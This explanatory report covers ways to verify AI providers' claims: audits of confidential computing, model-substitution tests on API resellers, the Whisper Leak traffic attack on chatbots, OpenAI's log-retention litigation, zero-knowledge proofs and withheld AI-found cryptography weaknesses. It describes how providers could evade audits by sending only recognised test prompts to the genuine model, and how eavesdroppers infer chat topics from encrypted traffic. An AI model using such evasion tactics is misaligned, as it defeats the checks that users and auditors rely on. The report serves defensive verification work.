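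A published audit also becomes outdated. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that the code they read might differ from the code Meta launched. Since then, Meta has added web searches and a chatbot to Private Processing, and Google has announced a memory for its assistant. Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres on 8 June 2026, after the German researchers finished their tests and three weeks before they presented the results. None of the four examinations covers these changes.

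Repeated audits are one answer. The accounting firm Ernst & Young regularly audits how Apple prepares its servers, but not the AI software. Apple's *SOC 3* report (2026) covers the year to 30 April 2026. Hess and colleagues recommended narrower follow-up reviews as Meta's system developed. They also suggested that if Meta could not release a new version promptly, an outside reviewer should examine the changes and publish the result.

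Attestation could make such reviews more useful, because auditors could publish the fingerprints of the software versions they examined. Anyone could then compare those fingerprints with the public log to see whether the company had since switched to software that no outsider had reviewed.

### What each kind of review can catch

A commissioned audit is best at finding faults inside the servers before anyone uses them. One such fault was the unmeasured settings file in Meta's system. A researcher with only a phone could have sent thousands of requests to a compromised server and received normal answers and valid attestations every time. Finding the fault required access to the server's code or program files. Independent researchers also usually start after a product's release, when its users are already exposed.

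Independent research is better than a commissioned audit at finding differences between what a company has described and what it runs. An auditor could have discovered that Apple's servers skipped two checks if Apple had asked for tests of the live service. But auditors often work from a copy of the code, and NCC Group tested Meta's service only in development environments. Outsiders start with the product that customers use, and they can publish a weakness that the company has decided not to fix. Meta's auditors could do the same only because Meta allowed it, and their reports include the risks that Meta accepted.

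A company can change this division by giving outsiders some of an auditor's access. Apple publishes the program files for its servers, and an outside researcher used them to find the flaw that earned a $150,000 reward. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, an attacker might have been able to write files with full administrator rights while a server was starting, and to redirect sensitive data about AI requests to an outside machine. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, adds that the attacker would have needed a privileged position in the network, and that Apple has fixed the problem. Without the program files, only an auditor or an employee would have been likely to find the flaw.

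Rewards of this kind fall between the two types of review, because Apple paid for the findings but did not choose the researcher or set the questions. Apple also opened the system to review in stages, first giving early access to auditors and selected researchers, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

None of the four groups tested whether someone with access to a server could defeat the security of its chips. Trail of Bits did not attempt physical tampering. NCC Group did not examine AMD's or NVIDIA's own services for Meta, and it excluded the AMD platform from its work for Google. Dittmar and colleagues never had access to one of Apple's servers. Hess and colleagues did treat physical attacks as a real threat, and they advised Meta to fit its machines with protection that would show tampering and to document who had handled each processor before it entered service.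 They hoped outsiders would eventually be able to verify these measures too.

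## What outsiders can test without the company's help

Meta and Google let their auditors read private source code, but an ordinary customer has only an account, the answers and the encrypted connection that carries them. A customer can test a promise only if breaking it would change something they can observe. Switching to a cheaper model, for example, changes the wording of the answers. If the encrypted traffic gives information away, anyone can record their own traffic and look for the leak. But a customer can't detect that a company has secretly kept a copy of a chat, because the answer is the same whether the company keeps the chat or deletes it.

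### Which model answers

A business that pays for a named model through an API usually receives only text. Large models are expensive to run, so a provider has a reason to substitute a smaller one or to quantize the model (store its weights less precisely). The customer can rarely detect this from a single answer, because language models generate text partly at random and even the right model's answers to the same question vary.

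Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole sets of answers instead. They tested providers of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, so they could run a genuine copy as a reference. In a typical test they used 25 prompts and collected an average of ten answers to each, both from the provider and from the reference copy. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same character. Then they computed a distance:

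distance = (average similarity within the provider's answers) + (average similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 120 positions on average. If a provider's answer and a reference answer also match at 120, the distance is 120 + 120 − 2 × 120 = 0. If they match at only 100, the distance is 120 + 120 − 2 × 100 = 40. Chance alone produces small distances, so the researchers compared the genuine model with itself many times and flagged a provider only if its distance was larger than chance could plausibly explain.

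In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) from nine companies, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by the Llama weights Meta had released. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from one of them were about as different from the genuine Llama model's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model.

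A difference shows that customers were not getting what Meta had published, but it does not prove that the provider cheated. The provider may have quantized the model, added a hidden watermark to the text or set an option incorrectly, and the test does not show which. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers published their software, so a sceptic can repeat the test.

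The method needs a reference, but outsiders do not have the weights of closed models such as GPT and Claude. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the companies' official services as the reference in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They investigated "shadow APIs", resellers that offer cheap access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

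Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model supports the suspicion of substitution but does not prove it, and that a service that passes today may change models tomorrow. Their approach can show that a reseller's answers differ from OpenAI's, but not whether OpenAI itself is running the model it names. To check OpenAI, customers can at most compare its current answers with its earlier ones to see whether something has changed.

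A dishonest provider can make detection harder by recognising test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires a test to resist such evasion. Its own test needs only one answer to each prompt, so the auditor doesn't raise suspicion by repeating questions. The auditor checks where the provider's answer ranks among many answers from a reference copy of the model. If the provider is using the same model, every rank is equally likely.

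A provider can also substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as more randomness or a penalty for repeating words, and an auditor has to tolerate those differences. Once the researchers had adjusted the two earlier tests to tolerate them, neither could detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

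Their own test gives each answer a score:

z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>t</sub>²)

Here s<sub>t</sub> is higher when token *t* is less probable under the claimed model. H<sub>t</sub> is the average of s<sub>t</sub> over the tokens that model would generate, and σ<sub>t</sub>² is the variance. Answers from the claimed model should score near zero, and very few should score above 3. A provider's settings shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that remain unusual after the auditor corrects for that shift. The auditor therefore first finds the level of randomness that brings the average score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

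The test wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time across 26 endpoints. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, for less than 16 cents in API charges. The researchers made the substitutions themselves, so the figures do not measure how often real providers cheat.

The test never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. It detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. A provider that wants to save money undetected would probably choose a close relative of the advertised model, the kind of substitute the test is worst at detecting.

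### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chatbots normally display an answer as they produce it, a few tokens at a time. TLS encryption hides the text of each piece but barely changes its length. Someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider, a government agency or another person on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore see the approximate size of each piece and the pauses between them.

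McDonald and Bar Or (2025) found in *Whisper Leak* that this pattern can reveal the topic of a chat. The two Microsoft researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and wrote 100 versions of a question about it. They sent these and 11,716 unrelated questions to 28 commercial models, recorded their own encrypted traffic and trained software to recognise the topic. The software scored above 98% for many of the models, on a scale where 100% means finding every target chat without a false alarm. The researchers needed no help from the AI companies and found no fault in the encryption itself.

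The researchers then estimated what an eavesdropper could do if only one chat in 10,000 was about the topic. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that the eavesdropper could identify a fifth of the target chats with no false alarms. Microsoft's own announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), acknowledges that these are projections from limited data. The test used about 11,700 unrelated questions, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, the eavesdropper would flag about five innocent chats for every target chat found. An oppressive government might still act on such a list.

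The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI added protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes, and some never replied. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, disguises the length of each piece of the answer by adding a random amount of meaningless text. Providers can also send several tokens together or insert dummy messages.

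None of these remedies removes the leak completely. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, random text lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet Microsoft considers what remains no longer a practical risk. Both can be true, because a small drop in the score can make a rare topic much harder to find. In another set of results for the same model, the score was 93.4%, and the 10,000-to-one projection implied that an eavesdropper who tried to catch a tenth of the target chats would have been wrong about 98% of the time. But Microsoft was judging its own repair, and the researchers expected attacks to improve with more data.

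A later study suggests that the underlying problem remains. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. From the traffic alone, their software identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as summarising or writing code, with an average accuracy of 76.7%, compared with about 17% for guessing. But they ran freely available models on their own server, so the study does not measure how well OpenAI's or Microsoft's protections work.

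Outsiders can test the claim "encrypted in transit", and their tests have shown its limits. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the words of a conversation, but the company has to take extra steps to hide the subject. This is true even if the service uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), because the answer still has to travel from the protected server to the user.

### What the company keeps

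No comparable experiment can confirm that a company keeps nothing, because it can secretly copy a chat without changing any later answer. The German researchers' test of Apple's service had the same limit. Customers can occasionally disprove a promise to delete chats, for example when a supposedly deleted chat appears in a leak, but years without such a discovery are only weak evidence that the company keeps its promise.

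A promise can also stop being true without any change in the product. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other news organisations later joined the litigation. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting some of these logs. The judge at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and many privacy laws.

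On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Users who deleted a chat could no longer assume that OpenAI would erase its copy, and they could not have detected the change from the model's answers or the encrypted traffic. OpenAI later said that it stored the data separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, but users could not verify this either.

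A few days later, Wang refused to reconsider. On 26 June, a second judge, Sidney Stein, also turned OpenAI down, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Stein thought it reasonable to infer that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that on 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement the two sides had negotiated to end the general order. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended as of 26 September. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and keep preserving data from certain accounts listed in the agreement. OpenAI told users in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*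 (2025) that it no longer had to retain their chats indefinitely, but that the *Times* was still demanding a set of data from April to September.

The dispute then moved to chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. The news organisations obtained an order for 20 million conversations, which OpenAI resisted on privacy grounds. OpenAI said it had selected them at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and was removing names, passwords and other identifying details. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, responded in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data.

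In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. They say an employee's sworn testimony contradicted the company's earlier statements (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also accuse OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, describes a further allegation that OpenAI had assembled a database of about 78 million anonymised chats before the *Times* sued.

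OpenAI rejects the accusations, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). On 2 November 2026 the copyright case was still awaiting a ruling that could decide it without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Opponents who could demand documents and question employees under oath were still arguing after more than two years about which logs OpenAI had kept and which it had deleted, so a customer with only an account has no chance of finding out.

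Companies also change their retention rules voluntarily. Axios reports that Anthropic expected customers used to zero retention to dislike the 30-day rule for its most capable models, but considered the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. A customer has to reread the terms to notice such a change.

Outsiders likewise can't test a company's internal controls unless the company gives them access. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, after outside evaluators with deep access had tested that monitoring.

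### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can let outsiders check a company's computation without seeing its secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that feel identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

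For an AI service, the statement is that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular prompt. The process has three steps:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and sends back the answer with a proof.
3. The user's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

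This method would work on closed models, where statistical tests fail, because the user doesn't need a copy of the weights. It would also cover every answer that came with a proof, so a provider could not secretly substitute a cheaper model for one request in ten. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof of a few kilobytes for each layer of the model, so many machines can work on the proofs at once. The user then checks the commitment against the model's announced identity.

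The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. *DiFR* (2025) collects other published measurements of the computation required, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a company trained a model, provides more recent ones.

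| System | Weights in the model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One run of the model | 803 seconds |
| A general-purpose system by Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | One token | About 2,646 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The main operations on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

The figures are not strictly comparable because the systems prove different amounts of work. Even the fastest system is far too slow for conversation, since a chatbot normally needs only a fraction of a second per token. *DiFR* cites an estimate that zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-weight model. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. It is probably too pessimistic, because a model can process a finished text in one run and a single proof could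 cover many tokens. Even so, Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude, which is one reason companies have chosen TEEs instead.

Proofs also place heavy demands on hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that the first limit is a machine's memory, which determines which computations it can prove at all. The speed of moving data then limits how fast it can prove them. The leading companies' models are probably much larger than 13 billion weights, though the companies do not publish the sizes.

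Checking only part of the work takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a lightweight method in which the company commits to all the intermediate results of a computation, then reveals those along selected paths through the model. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the user's check takes about 12. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and discloses some of the model's weights. This method gives less certainty than proving the whole computation, but it could deter a provider that would lose its customers if caught cheating.

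Even a fast and complete proof would not show that chats are private. The proof keeps the company's model secret, but the company still has to read the prompt to run the model, so it could produce a valid proof for every answer and still keep a copy of every chat.

### Claims, checks and gaps

| Claim | Possible check | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The named model, with public weights, writes the answers | Compare many answers with those of a genuine copy | That the provider never substitutes a close relative, or will not do so later |
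| The named model, with secret weights, writes the answers | Compare a reseller with the official service, or the official service with its own past answers | That the official service runs the model it names |
| A particular model computed this answer | Verify a zero-knowledge proof, if the company supplies one | What else the company did with the prompt |
| Eavesdroppers cannot read the chat | Inspect the encrypted connection | That the size and timing of the traffic do not reveal the topic |
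| The company has disguised its traffic patterns | Record one's own traffic and try to recognise topics | That better software or more data would not succeed |
| The company deletes chats or never stores them | None from outside; a court or auditor can search the company's systems | That no copy exists where nobody looked |

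## Encryption flaws that AI companies found and will not publish

Anyone can check which published algorithms encrypt their connection to a chatbot. That check became less informative in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies have not said which algorithms depend on that mathematics, so customers cannot tell whether their connections use those algorithms.

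### The agencies' warning of 2 December

The US government mentioned the discoveries first, on 2 December 2026, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had reported findings that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks the same day to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

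Post-quantum cryptography is a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, according to the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of the mathematical problems behind today's encryption. Nobody has built one yet, but the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, as ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports. The new algorithms run on ordinary computers and rely on different mathematical problems. NIST released three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after a selection process that began in 2016, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

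The migration was therefore under way before the AI companies found anything. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order earlier in the year had brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. The warning still surprised specialists. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that it was "quite rare". Within hours, eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the two AI developers, endorsed the agencies' advice in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

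### The joint statement of 5 December

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail three days later. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but will now do so in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

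OpenAI and Anthropic did not name any algorithm and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings only weaken some of the assumptions behind an algorithm or break it completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

On 6 December, Axios published *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an account of private talks under way since the summer that does not name its sources. According to the report, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not cracked it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause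 this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

Reports disagree about whether the companies paused work. *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws*, an AFP story in Gulf News, took the joint statement as a sign that both companies were still running encryption tests. On 7 December, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

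### Public algorithms with undiscovered flaws

The algorithms that protect the internet are mostly published standards, and cryptographers have studied the main ones for decades. That openness did not guarantee that they were sound. Kerckhoffs required a system to stay secure when its design was known, but he never claimed that publishing the design would make it secure. Still, this is more troubling than the case of WEP, the weak Wi-Fi standard, because far more experts had looked for flaws in the internet's main algorithms.

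Openness did help the AI companies find flaws, because they could study the mathematics without asking permission or taking a radio apart. A flaw in a secret algorithm might have stayed hidden for longer. But a hostile government with a capable AI model can study the same mathematics.

Surviving years of public analysis is evidence that an algorithm is secure, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the analysts were. If AI models can find flaws that people missed, decades of failed human attempts to break an algorithm are weaker evidence than they seemed. NIST (2026) drew a similar conclusion on 3 December, calling it "prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate earlier projections in light of what AI can now do.

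Withholding the methods also created a dependence that Kerckhoffs's second requirement rules out, because until users have migrated, their security depends partly on attackers not knowing the methods, as well as not knowing the key. If the methods leak, everyone who uses the affected algorithms will have to replace them, which takes far longer than changing a key. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that others could too. The companies acknowledge this, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs".

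This dependence should be temporary, and how long it lasts depends on how quickly people can replace an algorithm. According to Otto, the NSA's guidance treats being easy to replace as at least as important as strength. That extends the old rule that the secret part of a system should be the easiest to change. The public part should also be easy to change, in case somebody finds a flaw in it.

### What supports "no immediate threat"

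Several bodies have now said they see no immediate threat, but they did not reach that conclusion independently. The agencies wrote that they made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also saw no immediate threat, and its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid". But *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had briefed the centre. If the companies underestimated the danger, the agencies may have done so too.

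The two statements also don't rule out every threat. A method that let one government read the messages of a few chosen targets today would be an immediate threat, but not an "immediate and widespread" one. The companies used the phrase "an immediate threat to the public" without specifying how long "immediate" lasts. Both statements would be consistent even with the situation Axios described, in which the companies could plausibly break some encryption if they spent enough on computing.

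The companies' behaviour is better evidence than their statements. They gave themselves until mid-2027 to migrate, which would be reckless if they thought an attacker could already read their traffic. They have good reason to protect their own secrets, so the schedule suggests that they believe what they said. The evidence is limited, because a large company might need several months to migrate even if the danger were immediate.

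Outsiders could assess another discovery from the same week because Anthropic published it. On 30 November the company released papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. The papers describe a theoretical weakness, and Anthropic said it was now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that within days outside cryptographers had judged the result interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. NIST also assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

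Outsiders could not do the same for the withheld findings, which were easy to confuse with the published lattice papers. Otto's report of 2 December presented the NSA's advisory as a response to those papers, but the companies later said that the withheld weaknesses were unrelated to the papers. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, noticed that NIST's expression of confidence seemed to cover only the published research, though readers could have taken it to cover the withheld findings too.

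### The case for withholding

The best reason to keep the methods secret is that defenders need time. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, describes the steps in the NSA's guidance. Operators have to list everywhere they use cryptography, set up new authorities to issue digital certificates, replace the old certificates, re-sign software and update devices. Some steps cannot start until others are finished, and the whole process will take months to years. Federal agencies may also have to wait for products, since only 16 post-quantum implementations had the relevant government certification in September 2026.

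If the companies published a working method now, attackers could use it throughout that time. Even naming the algorithm might help them, because a rival laboratory with a strong AI model could concentrate on one mathematical problem, knowing that it has a weakness.

Withholding the details also harms users less than it would if the remedy depended on them. R Street Institute observes that the recommended steps are the same however urgent the AI companies' findings are. An organisation can start its inventory without knowing which algorithm is weak.

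The companies defend their research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing such work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, keeping the results secret will not stop them for long either.

### The case against withholding

Users who know that something is wrong, but not what, cannot judge their exposure. Suppose a hospital can upgrade only half its systems in 2027. If a weakness affects an algorithm that keeps messages secret, the hospital should start with the connections that carry patient records, because a spy can record them now and decrypt them later, even if the hospital upgrades in the meantime. If a weakness affects digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, old recordings matter much less, and the hospital should first protect its software updates from forgery. The companies have not told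 hospitals which of these problems they face.

Owners of equipment they cannot update are in a worse position. They have to decide whether to replace it, isolate it or accept the risk, and the right choice depends on whether the equipment uses an affected algorithm.

The silence also has drawbacks. Johnson describes increasingly dire speculation online during the first week of December. Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into a hasty upgrade that interrupts important services, and the R Street Institute also warns against confusing "immediately begin" with "immediately finish". More detail might have calmed people, but it could also have frightened them if the findings are serious.

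Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. According to the Reuters report that Constantin relayed, the NSA may go further and require security clearances for AI cryptography work and the right to see the results first. The agency protects American systems, but it also breaks other people's codes, so it could have a use for an unpublished weakness.

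The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws that its agencies discover. Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. It is hard for outsiders to learn what the NSA knew about a flaw, even after the flaw becomes public. In 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the agency had known about Heartbleed, a serious bug in widely used encryption software, for at least two years and had exploited it. The NSA denied this.

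### How coordinated disclosure differs

Security researchers normally handle a dangerous flaw through coordinated disclosure. They tell the vendor privately, agree on how long it has to fix the flaw, and then publish. Midnight Blue did this with TETRA. The process took more than a year and a half, but customers learned which ciphers were affected and how.

| | Coordinated disclosure | The findings of December 2026 |
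|---|---|---|
| **Who hears first** | The vendor, who can repair the product | The US government |
| **Affected product** | The researchers name it, at the latest when they publish | The companies have not named it |
| **Date of publication** | The researchers set one, and may extend it | The companies have not set one |
| **Method** | The researchers usually explain it after a repair is available | The companies are withholding it |
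| **Advice to users** | Install a particular update or change a setting | Move to post-quantum cryptography |

Some of the differences are hard to avoid. No vendor owns a mathematical problem, so nobody can fix every product that relies on it with one update. A government can reach many more of the affected organisations than an AI company, so the companies had good reason to consult one.

The companies' failure to set a date for disclosure is harder to justify. A deadline reveals nothing about the method, and it gives slow organisations a reason to hurry. The companies could promise to name the algorithm by a set date and publish the method later, perhaps at the federal migration deadline of 2030. They might reply that much of the internet will still be vulnerable by then, and they could be right, since the phone industry took eight years to deal with A5/2. But a deadline would still make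 it harder for them to stay silent indefinitely, because researchers who extend one usually have to explain why.

### What the companies could show

A company can prove some things about a discovery without revealing it. The simplest way is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full write-up, which anyone can check against the document once the company releases it. The scientist Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram that he explained two years later. A fingerprint would establish by what date the company had written up its findings and prevent it from changing them unnoticed, but readers would learn nothing about the danger until the write-up was released.

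Outsiders could learn more by encrypting a message and challenging the company to read it. Nohl and Melette gave a similar demonstration in 2011, when they recovered a GEA-1 key on stage without publishing their full method. However, the company would have to name the algorithm, and if Axios is right that nobody has cracked encryption yet, the demonstration might work only on a deliberately weakened version. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle confirm that a method exists without disclosing it, but it would normally have to identify the algorithm too.

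These techniques can show that a weakness is real, which Whitehouse has already said, but they cannot rule out an immediate threat. That depends on what other people have discovered and how much computing power they have, so the public needs the judgement of experts who have seen the details.

In 1993, five outside experts reviewed the Skipjack cipher and published their conclusions without revealing its classified design. A similar panel could examine the AI companies' findings and report roughly how much an attack would cost, whether recorded messages are at risk and how long users can safely wait. Its findings would be more convincing than the 1993 review if neither the companies nor the NSA picked its members. The panel still could not rule out that another country had found the same weakness, but the public would have an estimate of the risk that did not come from the companies or the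 agencies they briefed.

By mid-2027, customers will be able to check one of the promises themselves by seeing whether their connection to ChatGPT or Claude uses post-quantum algorithms, though they won't be able to see whether the companies have also upgraded the systems behind it.
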